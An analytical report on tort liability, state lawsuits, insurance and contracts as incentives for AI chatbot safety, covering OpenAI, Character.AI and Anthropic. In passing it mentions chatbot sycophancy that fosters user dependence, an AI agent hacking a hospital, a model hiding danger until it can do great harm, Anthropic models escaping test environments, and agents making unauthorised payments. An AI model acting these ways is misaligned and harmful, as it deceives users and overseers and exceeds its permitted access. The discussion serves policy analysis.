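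However, the law already gives companies reasons to look for flaws, since plaintiffs can use skimped testing as evidence of carelessness, as the Raines are trying to do. In the example, if a developer that skipped an obvious test lost 80 per cent of its cases, not testing would cost it $8 million, so it would test. Strict liability, under which ignorance is no defence, has the same effect if victims can reliably collect, because the developer would then pay the full $10 million for the untested flaw.

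Records can also help a defendant. Evidence of precautions helped OpenAI defeat Walters's lawsuit and helped the chatbot company in Hangzhou. Developers also need tests to sell their models, so they are probably less likely to stop testing altogether than to avoid particular tests, write vague reports or keep the results private. OpenAI, for example, could have kept private its estimates of how many users were in distress.

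After the Hugging Face break-in, a coalition of states led by Iowa asked OpenAI in August to preserve its records and not to punish whistleblowers, which would make it harder for the company to hide what it knew. According to the Iowa Attorney General, the states also asked OpenAI to stop the tests that led to the hacking until it could show that it could run them in a controlled way. That demand need not discourage testing in general, because a test that injures outsiders is itself a danger. But a developer could wrongly conclude that it is safer not to examine its riskiest capabilities.

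### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company that meets stated conditions from some legal consequence, and one kind protects information. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence already prevents plaintiffs from using a later repair to prove negligence or a defect, so that companies will not hesitate to make repairs. The rule does not generally cover the tests that revealed the problem. California's version is narrower because the state's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that it does not apply to strict liability. The families in San Francisco may therefore be able to use a safeguard that OpenAI added later as evidence of a defect, though not of negligence.

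A 2005 federal statute keeps certain hospital analyses of medical errors out of lawsuits, but patients can still obtain their own records. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots, who can avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation if they report it promptly. If the hospital rule applied to chatbots, a bereaved family could obtain the conversation logs but not the developer's analysis of what went wrong.

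In the testing example, keeping the results secret would not be enough to get the developer to test for the flaw and repair it. If the flaw still cost the developer only $15 million in expected damages, testing and leaving the flaw in place would cost $5 million on average, while not testing would still cost only $3 million. Even a developer that tested for some other reason would not spend $25 million on the repair. Secrecy removes the penalty for knowing about the flaw but doesn't increase what the developer pays for the flaw itself. It could also make matters worse by depriving victims of the evidence they need to win.

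A second kind of safe harbour limits liability. A developer that follows an approved standard would be immune, or courts would presume that it took reasonable care. This would give developers certainty and could reduce needless refusals if the standard also limited how many harmless questions a chatbot may reject. But the standard would list precautions already known when it was written, so it would include Safeguard A and leave out Research B, as negligence does. Developers would have little reason to go beyond it.

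A more promising design would protect a test report only if the developer sent it to a regulator and fixed the flaw by a deadline, and would presume carelessness if the developer had not run an obvious test. Developers would have more reason to test, because testing would lose some of its legal risk and skipping an obvious test would become riskier. As Yao notes, California's SB 53 already requires frontier developers to have safety frameworks and report critical incidents, which provides part of what this design needs.

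### Punitive damages for near misses

Safe harbours do nothing about disasters that no company could pay for. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from such disasters. Weil proposes charging developers for that risk before a catastrophe happens, by adding punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that a court can compensate.

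Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network and does $5 million of damage. The evidence shows that releasing an agent so hard to control carried a one-in-10,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster, which is an expected harm of $1 billion. If half of such releases lead to a successful lawsuit over a smaller incident, the court would add $2 billion to the award. Developers would then pay an average of $1 billion per release.

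Weil would allow these damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways to prevent the smaller harm would also have reduced the larger risk. The hospital break-in might qualify, but the wrong answer about warfarin would not, because checking a drug database does nothing to keep a model under control. The proposal would therefore give developers a financial reason to fund research on controlling models, even if no court could have told them which study to carry out.

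*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of the proposal, concedes that the proposal deters only disasters that would follow smaller, more likely incidents. If a dangerous model behaved well until it could do enormous damage, there would be no near miss to sue over. Developers might also learn to prevent or conceal the small incidents without reducing the risk of disaster, which would bring back the knowledge problem in a worse form.

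Another difficulty is that the award depends heavily on the jury's estimate of the risk. If the jury put the chance of disaster at one in a million instead of one in 10,000, the award would fall from $2 billion to $20 million, and experts on AI risk disagree by at least that much. Supreme Court rulings also limit punitive damages. *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) indicated that they should rarely exceed nine times the compensation, which would be $45 million in the hospital case. *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) barred juries from punishing a company directly for harm to people outside the lawsuit.

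In a commentary for LawAI, Weil agrees that existing tort law does too little to deter very large harms but argues that courts could adapt it. By February 2026, when Harvard (2026) announced a talk on Weil's framework, the framework also included strict liability and insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. A legislature could adopt those two parts without the Supreme Court changing its position on punitive damages.

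### Eight states and OpenAI's claims of safety

The eight suits that state attorneys general filed against OpenAI on 14 October 2026 rely mostly on consumer protection statutes, which prohibit unfair and deceptive business practices. In a deception claim, the court compares what OpenAI told customers about ChatGPT with how ChatGPT behaves. It does not have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product or whose speech its answers are. The First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising.

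The states are Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They share lawyers and long passages of text but filed separately so that local juries can hear the cases, as Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC*. Their suits follow the pattern of Florida's, filed in June. According to Florida Phoenix's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) reproduces a page on which OpenAI describes its parental controls as "Built with safety in mind", and the complaint's first words are "Not so." Texas has since sued too, as Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports. No court appears to have ruled on the states' claims yet.

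Some of these suits do raise the question of classification. Arkansas also pleads negligence, public nuisance and defective design, and Florida pleads negligence and strict liability, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. OpenAI can still argue on those counts that ChatGPT is a service or that its answers are speech.

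A company can close the gap between its claims and its product by making the product safer or by claiming less. Which is more profitable depends on how much customers will pay for the claim. For example, a developer might be able to earn $40 million by advertising its chatbot as safe for teenagers, but the claim would be true only with a $60 million safeguard, and making the claim without the safeguard would bring a $100 million penalty. Installing the safeguard and advertising the chatbot as safe would lose $20 million, so the developer would do neither. If worried parents made the claim worth $80 million, the developer would gain $20 million by doing both.

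Promises about research are even easier to drop. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. A developer that had never made such a pledge could not face that allegation, even if it did less research. Holding companies to their promises is fair to customers who relied on those promises, but it also gives competitors a reason to avoid making any that a court could measure.

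Companies take a similar risk when they speak candidly. OpenAI's Sam Altman told Politico that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, quoted the remark when announcing the state's suit and replied that "we refuse to accept that" (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). Under Shavell's theory, some harm is also acceptable, because some precautions cost more than they save. That doesn't show that OpenAI struck the right balance, or that parents knew about it. But if officials attack reassuring statements as deceptive and frank ones as callous, a company's lawyers will advise it to avoid both.

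Other claims in the suits give developers less reason to stay silent. Zweifel-Keegan sorts Arizona's claims into five theories, only some of which concern false statements. One is that OpenAI hid its use of sycophancy and human-like behaviour to make users dependent. Another is that releasing a dangerous, addictive product without adequate testing or age checks was unfair, which could succeed whatever the company had said about safety. Arizona also objects to unlicensed medical, legal and accounting advice, and alleges that OpenAI hid hacking incidents caused by poorly secured tests. The claims about hidden facts give developers reason to disclose more, while the unfairness claims are a reason to make products safer.

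In reply, OpenAI points to its existing parental controls, break reminders and protections for teenagers, and it told the Associated Press that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). That average is weak evidence about the few who talk to it for hours, but the safeguards would be relevant to whether the product was unfair.

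The remedies may matter more than the legal theories. Arkansas is seeking $10,000 per violation from OpenAI (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). If a court counted each of 100,000 users who saw a misleading claim as a separate violation, the total would be $1 billion, regardless of how many people ChatGPT had injured. Such a penalty mainly gives companies reason to edit their advertising. An order to install specific safeguards would do more for safety, if the judge chose the right ones.

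Some of the states want much broader orders that would restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can demonstrate that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Unlike a damages award, such an order would make research like B a condition of doing business. But researchers have no agreed way to demonstrate alignment, so a judge would have to choose a test, and OpenAI would have reason to work towards passing it. The order would bind only OpenAI, so its competitors could continue without doing the research.

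## What companies, insurers and investors have done since the suits

Character.AI and OpenAI both changed how their chatbots treat teenagers and distressed users after bereaved families sued them. It is hard to show that the lawsuits caused the changes, because journalists, legislators and regulators were also pressuring the companies in the same months.

### Character.AI's restrictions on minors

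| When | Suits and rulings | Other pressure | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues (22 October) | National press coverage | Announces a suicide-prevention pop-up, a notice after an hour's use and model changes for minors (22 October) |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue | Texas's attorney general opens an inquiry | Announces a separate model for teenagers and plans for parental controls |
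| March 2025 | | | Starts sending parents weekly activity reports |
| May 2025 | Judge Conway lets most of Garcia's claims go forward | | |
| September 2025 | More families sue | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) orders seven companies to supply information about companion chatbots | |
| October 2025 | | California enacts SB 243; senators propose banning AI companions for minors | Announces an end to open-ended chat for under-18s (29 October) |

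Character.AI's October 2025 announcement limited teenagers to two hours of chat a day at first, with the limit falling to zero by 25 November. TechBriefly's *Character.AI to end chatbot access for users under 18* (2025) reports that the company planned to check ages with its own tool and outside services such as Persona, and might ask for a facial scan or government ID if those failed. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, lists the ban as in force from 25 November.

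The ban keeps minors out of the chats but doesn't make the characters' replies safer, so it is barely alignment work. It also works only as well as the age checks. While the company was still preparing the ban, Hwb, the Welsh government's education website, warned that users entered their own date of birth and could easily fake it. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) describes similar doubts about the new checks and praise from child safety advocates.

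### OpenAI's controls and retraining

| When | Suits | Other pressure | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | | Users mock ChatGPT's flattery | Withdraws an update to GPT-4o |
| Early August 2025 | | Press reports of users' delusions | Adds break reminders; releases GPT-5, trained to be less sycophantic |
| 26 August to 2 September 2025 | Adam Raine's parents sue | | Announces parental controls and special handling of acute distress |
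| September 2025 | | FTC orders; Adam's father testifies in the Senate | Announces age prediction; launches parental controls |
| October 2025 | | California enacts SB 243 | Retrains ChatGPT's default model on distress |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | Seven more suits | SB 243 takes effect | Begins using age prediction |
| April to May 2026 | Tumbler Ridge families sue in California | | Adds "safety summaries" |

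OpenAI said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would route some sensitive conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to a model that reasons before it answers, whichever model the user had picked. It did so because its tests found that such models follow safety rules more consistently. Some users disliked this. In September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded to "strong reactions" by explaining that the system switches models one message at a time (Willison, 2025).

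OpenAI has published more measurements than Character.AI. To reduce sycophancy in GPT-5, it scored the model's answers for flattery and used the scores in training. The GPT-5 system card, which describes the model's safety tests, gives an average sycophancy score of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early measurements of real use, sycophancy was 69 per cent lower in answers to free users and 75 per cent lower in answers to paying users.

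OpenAI drew on more than 170 mental health experts for the October retraining. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports a 65 to 80 per cent fall in unsatisfactory responses. OpenAI also ran automated tests that graded each response against the company's own description of good behaviour, and The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports the scores.

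| Subject of the test | Satisfactory before | Satisfactory after | Fall in unsatisfactory responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 27% | 92% | 89% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 61% |
| Emotional dependence | 50% | 97% | 94% |

The falls in the last column are all outside the 65 to 80 per cent range because that range is an estimate for ordinary use and the tests were much harder. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* explains that the company built the tests around cases its existing models were handling badly, and that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

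Choosing test cases this way can exaggerate an improvement. Suppose two models are equally good and each fails independently on a random tenth of prompts. If testers collect only the prompts on which the old model failed, the old model scores zero and the new one about 90 per cent. OpenAI's selection was less extreme, since the old model passed many of the tests, but it may still explain some of the gain. Clinicians who reviewed more than 1,800 responses found a smaller improvement, with the new model giving 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o. They agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

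The safety summaries of May 2026 address a complaint in several of the suits that ChatGPT missed danger that built up gradually. They carry earlier warning signs forward for the model to consider. OpenAI limited them to self-harm and harm to others. It found that users in everyday chats had no meaningful preference between answers with and without them, which is useful evidence that the safeguard has little downside for ordinary users. But OpenAI did not measure injuries, and it graded itself against a standard it wrote.

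### Whether the lawsuits caused the changes

Each explanation for the changes predicts something different.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Companies fix the features that plaintiffs complain about | The fixes match the complaints closely, including age checks, long conversations and sycophancy |
| Press coverage | Companies act on bad publicity even if nobody sues | OpenAI withdrew the flattering update within days |
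| New statutes | Companies do what the law requires, where it applies | Character.AI's ban goes further than SB 243 and also applies in Australia |
| Regulators' inquiries | Changes follow the inquiries | Character.AI announced its ban seven weeks after the FTC's orders, but OpenAI announced parental controls before them |
| Existing plans | Work begins before the suits | OpenAI released the less sycophantic GPT-5 19 days before the Raines sued |

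Much of OpenAI's work on sycophancy came from existing plans. The company had also said in early August 2025 that it was consulting more than 90 doctors about distressed users. Character.AI announced its first safeguards the day Garcia sued, so it must have started work on them earlier, although it may have known that a suit was coming.

In August 2025 Reuters revealed that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Senators and state attorneys general protested, and about two weeks after the report Meta said it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations and talk of self-harm with teenagers. No family had brought a prominent suit over a death linked to Meta's chatbots, so publicity and political pressure can be enough to prompt such changes. But Meta was already defending thousands of suits over social media, so its lawyers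 probably saw the legal risk already.

The pressures also reinforced one another. Reporters worked from the families' complaints, and Garcia and Adam Raine's father both testified before the Senate. Without the suits, there would have been less to report and probably less to investigate.

Character.AI attributed the ban to "reports and feedback from regulators, safety experts, and parents" and did not mention the lawsuits, according to *Inside Character.AI and OpenAI’s policy changes to protect younger and vulnerable users*. The omission is weak evidence that the suits played no part, because plaintiffs could use a statement crediting a lawsuit with making the product safer against the company.

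Internal records would be much better evidence. If, for example, engineers had scheduled age prediction for 2026 and managers moved it up in the week after the Raines sued, the suit probably caused the change. Researchers could also compare companies that families have sued with similar companies that they haven't, before and after each suit, although companies that haven't been sued also take warning from the suits. Based on the public record, the lawsuits probably hastened the protections for teenagers, but the evidence that they started the retraining on sycophancy is weak.

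Anthropic's recent changes followed incidents rather than suits. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*, reports that a configuration error let four Anthropic models get out of their test environments and reach real computer systems. The company then suspended some cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments. It had also delayed training its next base model by more than a month to improve protection against theft.

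### Exclusions and new policies

Most businesses carry commercial general liability insurance, which pays for claims such as a customer's fall on a wet floor or a libellous advertisement. Insurers usually build these policies from standard forms written by the Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026 the office introduced optional forms that exclude claims arising from generative AI. One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. Another removes cover only for that last category, and a third applies to separate policies for products and completed work.

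The forms therefore affect some of the claims in the chatbot cases more than others. A pharmacy chain with the broadest exclusion would have no general liability cover for claims by the customer who took ibuprofen with warfarin, or by someone its chatbot defamed. A general liability policy would not have covered Moffatt's claim for an air fare anyway, because such policies do not usually cover purely financial losses. The exclusion might also not have applied to Air Canada's chatbot if it only matched keywords to scripted replies, because the definition in Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* covers systems "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses".

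Nobody seems to know how widely insurers use the forms. In July 2026, a lawyer told Carrier Management (2026) that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use them. The same month, Joe Lam, who helped write them at Verisk, told Insurance Journal (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026) that he did not know how many insurers had adopted them. Jones Day's *AEye on coverage maximizing insurance for AI risks amid emerging exclusions* (2026) suggests that cyber, professional and directors' policies could still cover some AI losses.

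Insurers can also sell policies that expressly cover AI, though the law firm Fenwick finds exclusions more common. In 2025 the Canadian start-up Armilla began offering a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses when an AI system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. The policy might pay if, for example, a chatbot's share of correct answers fell from 95 per cent to 85 per cent.

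A policy like that gives a deployer reason to test its chatbot before buying cover and to watch for any decline in its performance afterwards. The policy would not pay for errors within the expected 5 per cent. An exclusion creates a cruder incentive, since it leaves the deployer with the whole loss and no guidance on which precautions are worth paying for.

### What Anthropic told investors

A company selling shares to the American public for the first time must file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, that describes the main risks to its business. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risks in Anthropic's 335-page filing of 26 October 2026, compared with 38 in SpaceX's.

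Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its models' outputs could lead to claims for product liability, negligence and failure to warn, and that it is unsettled whether AI systems are products or services. Almazora adds that the FTC had demanded information from the company that month about consumer protection and product safety. An earlier version of the prospectus also left open when an AI agent's acts bind whoever deployed it, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. The company gave deleted data and irreversible payments as examples of harm agents could cause.

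*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that a catastrophe might exceed what any "single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" could cover. Anthropic's insurers have already not fully paid for one large loss, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). That settlement concerned books Anthropic had collected for training, not chatbot outputs.

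Lawyers write risk factors to protect a company from investors who might later claim that it hid something, so a long list does not mean the company expects those events. The disclosures could still matter in court, because a developer that has warned shareholders that its AI agents might make unauthorised payments will have difficulty arguing, if sued over one, that nobody could have foreseen it. Foreseeability is one of the main arguments that AB 316 leaves defendants in California.

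A share price reflects too many things to show how investors value the legal risk, and people who buy Anthropic's shares get little power over its safety spending. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the co-founders has 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake can choose a majority of the directors. The directors must also weigh the interests of people the company affects. Competition may limit safety spending more than shareholders do, since Anthropic warned that additional safety testing could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

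### Moving the loss by contract

A developer and a deployer can agree in advance who will bear a loss. An indemnity is a promise to pay another party's losses, and a liability cap limits what one party can recover from the other. Suppose the pharmacy chain pays its developer $400,000 a year, and the customer who was hospitalised sues the chain alone and wins $2 million.

| What the contract provides | The chain bears | The developer bears |
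|---|---|---|
| No indemnity for injuries | $2 million | Nothing |
| The developer indemnifies the chain up to one year's fees | $1.6 million | $400,000 |
| The developer indemnifies the chain without a cap | Nothing | $2 million |

The contract does not bind the customer, who never signed it. If she sues the developer instead and wins, the developer owes her the full $2 million despite the cap. It can pass the loss on only if the chain has promised to indemnify it. The European Union's new product liability directive also stops companies from using contracts to limit what they owe an injured person.

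Large developers commonly promise to defend business customers against copyright claims over outputs, but they are much less willing to cover injuries. Anthropic's *K12 DPA*, its contract terms for schools, makes the customer responsible for judging whether outputs suit its purpose and whether a person should review them first. The customer must also tell its users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. An earlier version of Anthropic's general business terms contains the same clause. Under such terms, the developer can argue that the deployer chose to skip the review. But passing on the warning may protect a school as little as a disclaimer would have protected the clinic in Hamm.

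Deployers with enough bargaining power can shift losses to the developer. Sellers reports that Anthropic has given some uncapped indemnities, and the company warned in its prospectus that its existing caps may not be "enforceable or adequate" for claims over AI agents. As insurers exclude generative AI from deployers' policies, deployers have more reason to ask developers for indemnities. A developer that agrees takes on losses it may be unable to insure, but it is also best able to retrain the model.

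### Liability and innovation in other industries

Older industries provide better evidence on whether liability encourages safety research or discourages innovation. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared the liability costs of large American manufacturers in the early 1980s with their research spending. Higher liability costs went with more research spending, except at very high levels, where they went with less. At the average cost, liability raised research spending relative to sales by about 15 per cent. The link was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, which is consistent with companies responding to the threat of design-defect suits.

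Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied medical devices by comparing changes in a group affected by a legal shift with changes in a similar, unaffected group. In *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), they found that patents for medical devices fell by about 14 per cent when American states limited the liability of doctors and hospitals. The fall was mainly among inventors in those states. The likely reason is that doctors with less to fear from lawsuits will pay less for devices that prevent mistakes.

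*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), a study of implants, found that liability can also reduce innovation. Around 1990, after the maker of a jaw implant went bankrupt, injured patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a plastic used in the implant. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped selling materials for permanent implants, which had earned them very little. Patents for implants fell by about 36 per cent relative to those for other devices, while the suppliers' patenting of plastics did not noticeably change. Congress gave suppliers special protection from liability in 1998.

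The doctors' case is like that of a pharmacy chain that pays more for a safer model because it fears lawsuits. The implant case shows the risk of component liability, the theory that kept Google as a defendant in *Garcia*. A developer that earns little from chatbots for teenagers or patients could forbid those uses in its terms, which would leave small deployers without a supplier. However, a developer can train safeguards into a model that every deployer then receives, whereas DuPont could not have fixed a badly designed jaw implant by improving its plastic. Developers that run their own chatbots also can't escape liability by refusing to supply other companies.

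Viscusi and Moore's numbers do not apply to AI companies. Developers mostly publish their alignment work or keep it secret, so patents are a poor measure of it, and a count of inventions does not measure how many injuries they prevented. Too few chatbot cases have reached judgment to know yet whether AI companies' liability costs are moderate or very high compared with those of the manufacturers Viscusi and Moore studied.

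Galasso and Luo also found, in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (2021), that publicity can redirect research. After heavy press coverage in 2009 of patients who had received too much radiation from CT scanners, inventors patented more ways to reduce that risk. This supports the view that press coverage could have produced some of OpenAI's changes without a lawsuit.

### What settlements keep from other developers

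The settlement in *Garcia* ended the case before a trial could make the evidence public. Character Technologies' records might have shown when its staff first noticed the danger, which safeguards they had considered and what those would have cost. Other developers could have used that information to fix their own chatbots. The parties did not disclose the settlement amount, so a developer deciding how much to spend on prevention cannot use it to estimate what it might have to pay over a similar death.

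A family may reasonably prefer a private payment to years of litigation, and the company avoids an adverse verdict. Future users lose out, and they have no say in the agreement. Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act forbids courts to conceal information about a "public hazard", which can include a dangerous product. It is debatable whether a chatbot qualifies and how far the statute applies in a federal court like the one that heard *Garcia*.

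The National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes and publishes its findings even if the airline settles with every family, and federal law bars the use of its reports in damages suits. No American agency has the same job for deaths linked to chatbots.
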